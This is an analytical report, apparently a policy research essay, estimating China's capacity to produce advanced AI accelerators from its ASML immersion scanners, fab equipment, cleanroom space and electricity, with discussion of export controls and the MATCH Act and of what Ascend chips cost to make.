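These inputs are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's figure of 330 wafers an hour is for ASML's flagship machines, and most of China's scanners are an older model. A scanner also slows down when a layer needs more light or extra alignment measurements, and some of its passes are used for test wafers. Chinese factories don't publish their scanners' availability, but Dylan Patel's figure of 90% for EUV machines is a reasonable upper limit for China's scanners, since ASML fully supports the EUV machines.

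The table uses the earlier estimates of 37 to 57 immersion passes for a 7nm-class wafer and up to 67 for a 5nm-class wafer.

| Passes an hour | Availability | Passes a year | Wafers a month at 37 passes | At 57 passes | At 67 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 0.8 million | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 80% | 1.4 million | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 330 | 90% | 2.6 million | 5,900 | 3,800 | 3,200 |

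The same arithmetic gives the number of scanners needed to reach a 7nm-class target. The rows for a million H100e and for Nvidia's output assume that 35% of dies and 80% of packages work.

| Target | Wafers a month | Scanners, at 1.4 million passes a year each | Scanners, at 0.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100e a year | 8,250 | 3–4 | 5–7 |
| China's advanced output in early 2026, lower estimate | 20,000 | 6–10 | 11–17 |
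| SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, higher estimate | 45,000 | 14–22 | 25–39 |
| China's reported goal | 100,000 | 32–49 | 56–87 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 190,000 | 60–93 | 107–165 |

A scanner making 1.4 million passes a year would need about three or four months to make the passes for DeepSeek's reported cluster. A real factory would need somewhat more scanners than the table shows, because it can't divide the work perfectly among them and needs spares for breakdowns. Poor yields could raise the number much more. If only 13% of dies worked, matching Nvidia would take 160 to 250 scanners at the higher productivity and 290 to 440 at the lower one, which could be more than China has.

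### The scanners ASML has delivered

The best public count is an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a group that wants a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the estimate's breakdown by model and some of its yearly figures. In the table, the numbers for NXT:1980i machines before 2024 and for other models were calculated by subtraction.

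| ASML model | Delivered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | Before 2024 | About 91 |
| NXT:1980i | 2024 | About 90 |
| NXT:1980i | 2025 | About 89 |
| NXT:2000i | All years | 6 |
| NXT:2050i | All years | 22 |
| Other models | All years | About 45 |
| **Total** | **2012 to early 2026** | **343** |

ASML's published accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm these numbers, but other evidence roughly agrees. TrendForce, relaying a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts China's share of ASML's 2024 immersion systems at about 70%. If that was 90 machines, ASML sold about 129 in total that year. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* gives ASML's 2025 immersion shipments as about 130, so CTS's 89 would be 68% of them.

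Customs data show that the buying rush had begun by 2023. *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* reports that China imported $1.3 billion of Dutch lithography machines in September 2023, almost 20 times as much as a year earlier. New Dutch restrictions had just taken effect, with a grace period until January. That sum would buy about 14 immersion scanners at the current price of nearly $90 million each, but it may include other types of lithography machine.

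Deliveries probably slowed in 2026. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales, down from 33% in 2025. If immersion deliveries fell in the same proportion, China would receive about 54, and its total number of scanners would approach 400. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimated in November that about 350 were in operation. Both figures could be right, since some machines may be in storage or out of use.

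Another common figure is much larger. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) counts every kind of lithography machine as well as measuring tools, so its total is a poor measure of immersion capacity.

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CTS considers all 270 NXT:1980i scanners capable of making 7nm-class chips. Adding the 28 newer machines gives 298. However, these machines differ in accuracy. WinFuture gives an overlay error of 2.5 nm when two different NXT:1980i scanners print the layers. Heise gives 1.6 nm for a scanner China may buy, but that figure probably applies when one machine prints both layers. Two independent errors of 2.5 nm combine to about 3.5 nm, more than a third of the gap between N+3's finest wires. A factory can reduce the error by sending each wafer back to the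 same scanner for its most demanding layers, but then some wafers wait while other scanners stand idle.

### What the scanners do now

No public breakdown shows how many scanners make memory, older logic or advanced logic. The wafer counts suggest that advanced logic uses only a small part of the fleet. At 45,000 wafers a month and the lower productivity, it would need at most 39 scanners. At the higher productivity, the 179 scanners that China reportedly bought in 2024 and 2025 could support 7nm-class production of 370,000 to 565,000 wafers a month, about ten times the highest estimate of current capacity. Most of them must therefore be doing something else, running well below capacity or waiting for a factory. Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reports that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion.

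Memory production probably takes a large share of China's immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* forecasts that CXMT will reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Like SMIC, CXMT has to use multipatterning for its finest layers. At 1.4 million passes a year per scanner, CXMT would need 30 scanners for 10 immersion passes per wafer, or 60 for 20 passes.

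Beijing could reassign some of these machines. The US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that state-owned companies provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so Beijing already owns many of the buyers. If it moved ten scanners from CXMT to advanced logic, CXMT would lose about 58,000 wafers a month, a sixth of its planned output, assuming each memory wafer needs 20 passes. China could then pattern another 20,000 to 32,000 advanced logic wafers a month, which would at least double the lower estimate of its advanced logic output.

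This could be a poor trade for AI, because accelerators need memory too and China is already short of it. Memory is also expensive, after DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

Older logic chips might be easier to give up. If an older wafer needs ten immersion passes, each additional 7nm-class wafer takes the scanner time of about four to six older ones. China would then have fewer chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, or would have to import more. It may give up very little at first if many of the newer scanners are underused.

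### Keeping the scanners running

An immersion scanner needs regular maintenance. Its laser fires thousands of pulses a second, and the laser's electrodes gradually erode. Engineers also have to replace worn parts, update the software and recalibrate the lenses and moving stages. According to Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna, three companies hold over 80% of the market for the lasers, and one of them, Cymer, belongs to ASML. Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection lenses since 1983.

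China also depends on foreign suppliers for the machines and materials used with a scanner. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the world market for tracks, which coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern after exposure. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography. A state could stockpile metal parts for years, but resist degrades in storage.

According to TrendForce's account of the CNAS report, the scanners need ASML's service about every six months, and the fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year without it. It's hard to make a forecast from this, but we can calculate the effect of different failure rates. If half the working scanners failed each year, 343 would fall to 172 after one year, 86 after two and 43 after three. Those 43 could still pattern 45,000 advanced wafers a month, even at the lower productivity, if China used them for nothing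 else. If half failed every six months, only 21 would remain after two years. They might be just enough for the same output at the higher productivity, but very few would be left for memory or older chips.

Output of advanced chips could fall sooner than expected from these numbers, because a scanner can lose accuracy before it stops working. A machine whose overlay error has grown by a nanometre or two may be too inaccurate for N+3's finest wires but still accurate enough for chips that need only one exposure per layer.

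However, China has many scanners it could strip for parts. About four-fifths of the fleet belongs to one model family, so parts from one machine should often fit another. Chinese factories have also upgraded older scanners through unofficial channels, and sources in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) thought even Zeiss lenses might be available second-hand. A state that ignores cost can pay high prices for such parts and hire experienced engineers, but it may find ASML's diagnostic software harder to replace.

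### Present rules and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models in 2023, and extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i in September 2024. The Dutch government can still approve individual deliveries. If CTS's estimate of 89 deliveries in 2025 is right, the licence requirement did little to slow sales.

American rules also apply to Dutch machines that contain American technology, although a foreign product is normally exempt if its American content is small enough. South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reports that Washington removed that exemption for certain scanners, including the NXT:1980Di. But according to the House committee, the restrictions on these older models cover particular companies and factories, so most Chinese buyers could still order them. A machine bought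 for ordinary chips could therefore end up making advanced ones. SMIC's licensing of its best processes to Hua Hong makes that more likely.

Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that the rules still allow ASML to do basic maintenance on scanners already in China but limit upgrades that would noticeably improve performance. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of its machines in China, though not with American spare parts subject to export controls.

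The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026 as H.R. 8170 and S. 4281, would go much further. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to anyone in China and end servicing at factories belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which Washington would impose its own licensing requirements on their companies. @lithos_graphein says only the Senate version includes the servicing ban, but Tom's Hardware reports that H.R. 8170 does too.

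The bill was not yet law on December 4, 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April. Negotiators hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before December 20, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

Supporters want to act while China still depends on foreign scanners. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, argues that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. CTS proposes restricting both sales and service to stop factories from using machines they bought for older chips to make advanced ones.

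The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying allies should decide on controls together. The Netherlands also has a large commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

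ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML would lose business under the bill, but his argument has some merit. Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's scanners because they work better, and a ban would push them to use domestic machines and help improve them. China was already trying to replace ASML, however. A 2015 government roadmap set a goal of producing immersion scanners domestically before 2025 (CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*).

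A ban on new sales alone would probably have little effect on AI logic chips for several years, because China already has far more scanners than it uses to make them. The servicing ban could have a much larger effect. But if the bill became law in late December, allies would have until late May 2027 to respond, which would give Chinese factories several months to collect parts. Faisal reports that Washington might still grant some servicing licences, because a sharp fall in Chinese chip production could raise prices worldwide.

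### Chinese-built immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back production.

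Reports differ on who makes the scanners. Reuters, relying on a single unnamed source, named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital. Aishengna reportedly absorbed teams from two older companies, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). In September the Financial Times named Yuliangsheng, with support from SMEE and Huawei, and gave a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026. The reports may describe the same programme, but the difference between five and 12 machines remains unexplained.

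It's also unclear how many machines have left the factory. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered its first five. A day earlier, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) had said deliveries were planned for later in the year.

SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025, and Huawei is testing one on its own production lines. The scanners are eventually meant to make advanced AI chips, but the tests so far use simpler ones. Some prototypes reportedly contain Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lasers are another weak point. Tom's Hardware reports that China's RSLaser has a prototype suited to machines for the 90nm and 65nm generations. However, a Chinese post that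 TrendForce cites says an RSLaser source already powers SMEE's 28nm-class scanner.

Such announcements warrant caution. SMEE built a prototype DUV scanner in 2011 but never achieved steady commercial sales, and a shareholder retracted a 2023 claim that SMEE had developed a 28nm-class machine.

Still, a few mediocre scanners could be useful. If the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 each completed 0.8 million passes a year, they could support 29,000 to 44,000 7nm-class wafers a month, more than the lower estimate of China's advanced output in early 2026. They would have to align layers accurately enough for multipatterning, but their makers have published no figures for this accuracy, known as overlay. Less accurate machines could take over older chips or simpler layers and free ASML's scanners for the finest layers. The 7nm-class estimate includes 6 to 16 passes per wafer for upper layers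 that need only a single exposure.

Forecasts differ by several years. The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS points to a rise in Chinese patents, especially for lasers, but patents are weak evidence that a company can build reliable machines.

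AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses a harder test, which is whether China can build a commercially viable scanner that can make 7nm-class chips. It predicts that this will happen between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. One of its methods starts from the 30 years between the industry's first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's commercial 7nm production in 2018. That method may be too pessimistic, because China can study working versions of the machines that the pioneers had to invent. A state that ignores cost could also start using a scanner before it was commercially viable.

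### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is much less advanced. Engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that TrendForce cites. They reportedly built it by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and can produce EUV light, but as of late 2025 it had not made a working chip.

The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports a target of mass production by 2028. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China could demonstrate a single system but is unlikely to develop one for high-volume production within ten years. UBS also considers a Chinese EUV tool unlikely within the next decade. Chinese media reported in 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed the reports.

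China might gain more from an ASML EUV machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had gone missing. At Patel's rate for EUV machines and ten EUV passes per wafer, one machine could pattern nearly 5,000 wafers a month, but only if someone could install it, supply its parts and keep it running without ASML's help.

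## Factories, cleanroom space and electricity

China has enough immersion scanners to pattern several times as many advanced wafers as it does now. But a factory also needs machines to etch, coat, clean and inspect the wafers between exposures, and SMIC's waits for some equipment can now reach two years or more. Electricity is a smaller problem. Making a million H100e a year would take about 34 megawatts (MW) in the factories, and running them would take about 2,200 MW in data centres, which China can supply. Matching Nvidia's output would be much harder, because each year's chips would raise China's total power demand by about as much as it usually grows in a year.

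### What extra patterning adds to a factory

A fine layer made with EUV may need only one exposure and one or two etches. Making it by SAQP with three cut masks takes four exposures and about ten etches. One etch forms the cores, two shape the spacers, two remove the cores, one transfers the pattern between the two spacer rounds, three make the cuts, and one carries the finished pattern into the film below. The layer also needs two spacer depositions and more coating, cleaning and measurement. The factory therefore needs more of nearly every kind of machine, though not ten times as many etchers, because one etcher can do several of these steps in a single visit.

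The effect on the whole wafer is smaller because most layers don't need EUV. Based on the mask counts given earlier, a 5nm-class process needs 70 masks with EUV and 100 to 115 without it. If equipment and floor space grow in proportion to the number of masks, a factory without EUV must be about 50% larger to start the same number of wafers.

When TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its first 5nm factory, in January 2018, it planned to spend over NT$500 billion (then about $17 billion) on three phases, with more than 160,000 m² of cleanroom and capacity for over a million wafers a year. It expected the first phase to reach volume production in early 2020. That is about $2 billion and 19,000 m² of cleanroom for each 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Without EUV, the same capacity would need roughly 30,000 m² of cleanroom.

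Scanner prices give a rough check on the cost. By the earlier estimates, making 10,000 7nm-class wafers a month takes three to nine immersion scanners, which together cost about $280–780 million. If scanners make up a fifth of the equipment bill, all the equipment costs $1.4–3.9 billion.

Factories for older processes are much cheaper. According to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026), state-owned investors are paying $834 million for a 20% stake in a new Hua Hong plant that will make about 55,000 specialty wafers a month. That values the plant's equity at about $4.2 billion, or $760 million per 10,000 wafers a month. Production is due to start by December 2027. TrendForce describes what seems to be the same project, but with a total investment of only 3.8 billion yuan (about $550 million) and completion by January 2027. That sum would buy about six immersion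 scanners, so it may cover only the building.

Multipatterning and the resulting queues also make each wafer take longer to produce. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A slow factory can finish as many wafers a month as a fast one if it keeps more in progress, but its engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has worked, and new capacity takes longer to produce chips. In the earlier example of a foundry growing from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month within a year, the accelerators sold that year came from about 400,000 wafers. An eight-month delay would reduce that to about 285,000.

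### How much advanced capacity China has

Estimates of China's capacity for 7nm-class and finer chips differ widely, partly because some cover installed capacity and others cover output or goals. The lower estimate used so far, under 20,000 wafers a month, comes from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. One of its sources also described a goal of adding another 500,000 by 2030. Improve the News quotes the bank UBS, which heard of a target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 in industry discussions. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) describes a smaller plan at Huali Microelectronics (HLMC), the Hua Hong group's contract chipmaker.

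| Origin of the figure | What it describes | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity in 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity in 2027 | 80,000 |
| Nikkei Asia | China's output in early 2026 | Under 20,000 |
| Nikkei Asia | China's goal for 2027 or early 2028 | 100,000 |
| UBS, in Improve the News | China's goal for the end of 2027 | 150,000–160,000 |
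| Reuters | HLMC's planned capacity at the end of 2026 | A few thousand |

The goal for 2030 is hard to believe. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (经济观察报, Economic Observer, 2026) puts SMIC's total capacity in September 2026 at the equivalent of 1.12 million 200 mm wafers a month. That equals about 500,000 wafers at 300 mm, most of which carry older chips. To meet the goal, China would have to build the equivalent of a second SMIC in four years and use all of it for advanced processes. The new factories would need 160 to 435 immersion scanners, and China had received only about 343 in total by early 2026.

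### Where the wafers go

Phones take a large share of the advanced wafers. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026), Huawei has shipped 100 million Kirin phone processors since 2023. Each is about 140 mm², so about 450 fit on a wafer. If 60% work, Huawei has needed about 370,000 wafers over roughly three years, or about 10,000 a month. The number could be lower because some cheaper models may have smaller dies.

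Huawei's AI chips probably need no more than that. Epoch AI expects the 2026 output to include 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 of the older 910Cs. At the yields assumed earlier, the 950s take about 4,500 wafers a month. The 910Cs would take another 5,600 if SMIC made all their dies and 20% worked, but some of the dies come from Huawei's TSMC stockpile.

Phone and Ascend chips together therefore use about 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei Asia's figure for the country's entire output. If Patel and colleagues are right about capacity, about 40,000 wafers a month of that capacity serves other customers, yields fewer working chips than assumed here, or is on lines that are not yet running fully.

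Other customers want wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Cambricon, one of the competing companies, aimed to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Some capacity is also counted before it can produce anything. In early 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the company had bought critical machines in advance but was still waiting for the equipment that goes with them. Some of those machines might therefore not reach full production that year, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. SMIC planned to add 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes. For Patel and colleagues' forecast to hold, more than a third of that new capacity would have to be at 7nm or below.

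The 10,000 wafers a month that Kirin chips use could instead hold enough Ascend 950 dies for about 1.2 million H100e a year, if enough memory were available. The government already has the means to arrange this, since Nikkei Asia's sources say central and local governments help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets.

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a switch would do China little harm, because other Chinese phone makers could still get processors from TSMC. They also believed that Huawei was getting its server processors and some of its network chips made at TSMC, leaving more of SMIC's capacity for AI.

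A new American rule has weakened that argument. Until November 19, 2026, TSMC or Samsung could make a 16nm or finer chip for a Chinese designer after checking that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Now the designer needs a US classification showing that the chip is not controlled, or the foundry needs a licence. Some companies that used foreign foundries are therefore considering Chinese ones, according to 经济观察报. The shift may be gradual. An executive quoted in the article expects most ordinary phone and car chips to get licences eventually, and moving a design to another foundry takes months because each has its own layout rules.

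### Why new factories take so long

In November 2026, Zhao said popular chipmaking tools were taking 16 to 24 months to arrive, and the scarcest were taking longer. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because of late deliveries, not a lack of money. SMIC was using 97.3% of its capacity. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the Chinese firm ICTIME, said customers had already been allotted nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and substantial new capacity would come only in the second half.

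A state can build cleanrooms while it waits for tools. TSMC expected Fab 18 to take about as long as SMIC now waits for tools, so construction need not add much delay if it starts early. The state could also take machines from factories that make older chips, but those factories are also full. Hua Hong's president, Bai Peng, said the company was unable to fill at least half its orders on average.

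Huawei has tried to get around SMIC's limits by building its own network of factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024 and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. At $1.4–3.9 billion per 10,000 wafers a month, that would buy capacity for 19,000 to 52,000 wafers a month if all of it went into advanced production. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. But some of them were still at an early stage that February, according to Nikkei Asia. PengXinWei was running development and pilot lines for Huawei, while Dongguan Guangmao, founded in 2023, was aiming to make chips finer than 10nm.

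HLMC could also add capacity. The SMIC licences that Ahmad and Wagner reported mean it doesn't have to develop a 7nm-class process from scratch, and it is preparing a 7nm line at its Fab 6, which already makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reports that Hua Hong's listed company has bought 97.5% of Huali. But TrendForce describes the purchase as covering Fab 5, which makes older chips, so it does not seem to include the 7nm line.

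TSMC expected Fab 18 to create about 4,000 jobs, or roughly 500 per 10,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a factory network matching Nvidia's output would need fewer than 15,000 workers, even with 50% more for multipatterning. Engineers who have already got multipatterning to work are much scarcer. When SMIC copied its advanced process from Shanghai to Beijing, it relied on its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, as the main technical adviser. Huawei has also sent technical help to Hua Hong.

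Rushing production can also slow these engineers down. Foundries normally reserve about 5% of their capacity for test and development wafers, but in the third quarter SMIC ran fewer of them to fill urgent orders. This gives customers more chips sooner but may delay improvements in yield.

### Electricity in the factory

TSMC's published electricity use works out at roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 300 mm wafer, averaged over all its processes. A wafer made by multipatterning probably takes more, even though immersion scanners use much less electricity than EUV machines. An EUV machine draws over a megawatt, so at 75 wafers an hour it uses at least 13 kWh per pass. An immersion scanner that draws 150 kW and exposes 200 wafers an hour uses less than 1 kWh per pass. Four immersion passes therefore use about 10 kWh less than one EUV pass.

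The extra etching, deposition and cleaning outweigh this saving. If a wafer with 80 masks takes 2,000 kWh, each mask accounts for about 25 kWh on average, including the power for pumps and air filters. Replacing one EUV mask with four immersion masks would add about 75 kWh of processing. Ten such layers would add about 650 kWh per wafer, net of the saving at the scanner.

At a generous 3,000 kWh per wafer, making the 99,000 wafers for a million H100e would take about 300 million kWh a year, or an average of 34 MW. Matching Nvidia's output would take about 780 MW. Even if the true figures were three times as high, the factories would use much less electricity than the chips they made.

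### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows how much power Chinese AI systems use. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for network switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but there are five times as many, so the whole system is almost twice as fast, at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

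Huawei's system also draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues put its electricity use per operation at 2.5 times Nvidia's in one place and 2.6 times in another. The disadvantage is smaller for work that depends on memory, because Huawei's system has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of capacity.

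Huawei's system draws about 530 kW if Nvidia's rack draws the commonly quoted 130 kW. It does arithmetic about as fast as 303 H100s, so it needs 1.76 kW per H100 equivalent (H100e). A million H100e would draw 1,760 MW, or 2,200 MW with an extra 25% for cooling and other equipment.

| System | Power for a million H100e, including cooling |
|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 2,200 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 880 MW |
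| Nvidia Rubin, from Dylan Patel's estimate | 560 MW |

Systems built with the newer Ascend 950 could need more or less power. If each 950 and its share of the network drew as much as a 910C does, the total would be about 3,500 MW, because it takes 60% more 950s than 910Cs to supply a million H100e. This is probably too high, since the 950's dies are 40% smaller.

CloudMatrix is also an imperfect guide to chips made by SMIC. Every 910B and 910C that Patel and colleagues knew had been taken apart contained dies from TSMC. For SMIC's N+3, the best public evidence comes from phones. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, while drawing 1 W to the Huawei core's 4.5 W. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design, and an AI chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units may compare better.

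### Can China ignore the extra power?

Patel and colleagues think that China's AI industry is short of silicon but not power, so inefficient chips are acceptable there. They point out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

This argument is convincing for a national supply of a million H100e a year. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts (GW), and its demand has been growing by about 5%, or 55 GW, a year. A million H100e would need 2.2 GW, which is about 0.2% of current demand, or two weeks' normal growth. The inefficiency still means that each site needs more transformers, cooling and network equipment. CloudMatrix, for example, uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back.

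The argument is much weaker if China tries to match Nvidia. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, 23 million H100e would draw about 51 GW, compared with 20 GW for the same computing power from Blackwells. China's electricity supply would have to grow roughly twice as fast as it does now in each year it made that many chips. It might manage this for a while by limiting other uses, but power would no longer be abundant.

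### Which limit comes first

The table shows what each target needs, with DeepSeek's cluster spread over a year. It assumes that 35% of dies and 80% of packages work. It leaves out memory, which may limit production before anything in the table does.

| Requirement | DeepSeek's cluster | One million H100e a year | Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 670 | 8,250 | 190,000 |
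| Cleanroom | 2,000 m² | 25,000 m² | 570,000 m² |
| Factory equipment | $0.1–0.3 billion | $1.2–3.2 billion | $27–74 billion |
| Factory power | 3 MW | 34 MW | 780 MW |
| Data-centre power | 180 MW | 2,200 MW | 51,000 MW |

None of these limits would stop DeepSeek's cluster. Each month it would need about one day's wafers from SMIC's existing lines, even if those lines start only 20,000 wafers a month. The cluster's planned site is also meant to have several times the power the cluster would draw.

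China already has the factory space, staff and power to make a million H100e a year. Doing so would take about 41% of the country's output by Nikkei Asia's figure, or 14% of the SMIC capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. The wafers would have to be diverted from other customers until at least the second half of 2027, and after that growth depends mainly on how quickly new tools arrive.

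Equipment would also be the first limit on matching Nvidia. China would need more than three times SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity, but tools are arriving late even for modest expansions. Experienced engineers would probably run short next, because dozens of new production lines would need them at once. Cleanrooms would take about two years to build, but China could start on them before it had the tools. Electricity would become a serious limit only if China solved these problems and began making tens of millions of chips a year.

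## What each accelerator costs to make, and who pays

An Ascend 950DT probably costs Huawei between $6,000 and $18,000 to make, and in September 2026 Huawei was quoting customers more than $37,000 for one. The logic dies account for less than a fifth of the manufacturing cost, even at a very poor yield, and memory accounts for far more.

### The price of a wafer

SMIC doesn't publish prices for individual processes. A common claim is that its 5nm wafers cost 50% more than TSMC's. The claim dates from March 2025, and TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) traces it to unnamed industry sources quoted by Wccftech. The same sources expected Huawei to use SMIC's 5nm process for the Ascend 910C, but SMIC makes that chip on an older 7nm-class process. The blog Live in the Future estimates that TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7nm wafer and $16,000 for a 5nm one, so a 50% premium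 would put SMIC's 5nm wafers at $24,000.

SMIC's newest accounts suggest a lower price. 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) calculates that SMIC earned about $440 million from smartphone wafers in the third quarter of 2026. By the earlier estimate, Huawei's Kirin processors take about 10,000 wafers a month, or 30,000 a quarter. If those wafers brought in all of that revenue, SMIC would be getting just under $15,000 for each. SMIC also makes other phone chips, so the price of a Kirin wafer would be lower than that.

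Factory costs give a similar range. Equipment costs $1.4–3.9 billion for each 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity, or $2,300–6,500 per wafer when spread over five years. Depreciation and amortisation make up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. If the share is the same on its advanced lines, a wafer costs $5,600–15,500 to make.

SMIC's accounts also provide evidence about its disputed capacity. SMIC earned an average of $1,008 per 200 mm equivalent wafer in the third quarter, or about $2,270 per 300 mm wafer. If it had sold 60,000 advanced wafers a month at $15,000 each, it would have earned $2.7 billion from them, and its other wafers would have sold for an average of about $136 per 200 mm equivalent, which is far too low. With 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the others would average about $740, which is plausible. SMIC must therefore be charging much less than $15,000 or selling far fewer advanced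 wafers than the higher capacity estimates suggest.

### The cost of an Ascend 950DT

At a 35% yield, a $10,000 wafer gives about 50 good dies, so each costs $200 and the two in an Ascend 950 cost $400. Because 20% of packages fail in assembly, the dies cost $500 per finished chip.

| Wafer price | Logic per finished chip, 35% die yield | Logic per finished chip, 13% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $1,300 |
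| $15,000 | $750 | $2,000 |
| $24,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | $5,400 |

The last row is an extreme case. TSMC reportedly plans to charge up to $45,000 for its 1.6nm-class wafers (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*), and that process is several generations ahead of SMIC's.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is a guide to the other costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the chip's HBM costs $2,900 and its packaging $1,100, and that the logic dies make up less than 15% of the total. That leaves about $1,500 for failed packages, the circuit board, power delivery and testing.

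Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia pays around $15 per gigabyte for HBM. Chinese companies pay several times the international price on the grey market, according to *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), in which the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI relays a Taiwanese news site. The table uses assumed prices of $15 and $60 for each of the 144 gigabytes in Huawei's 950DT.

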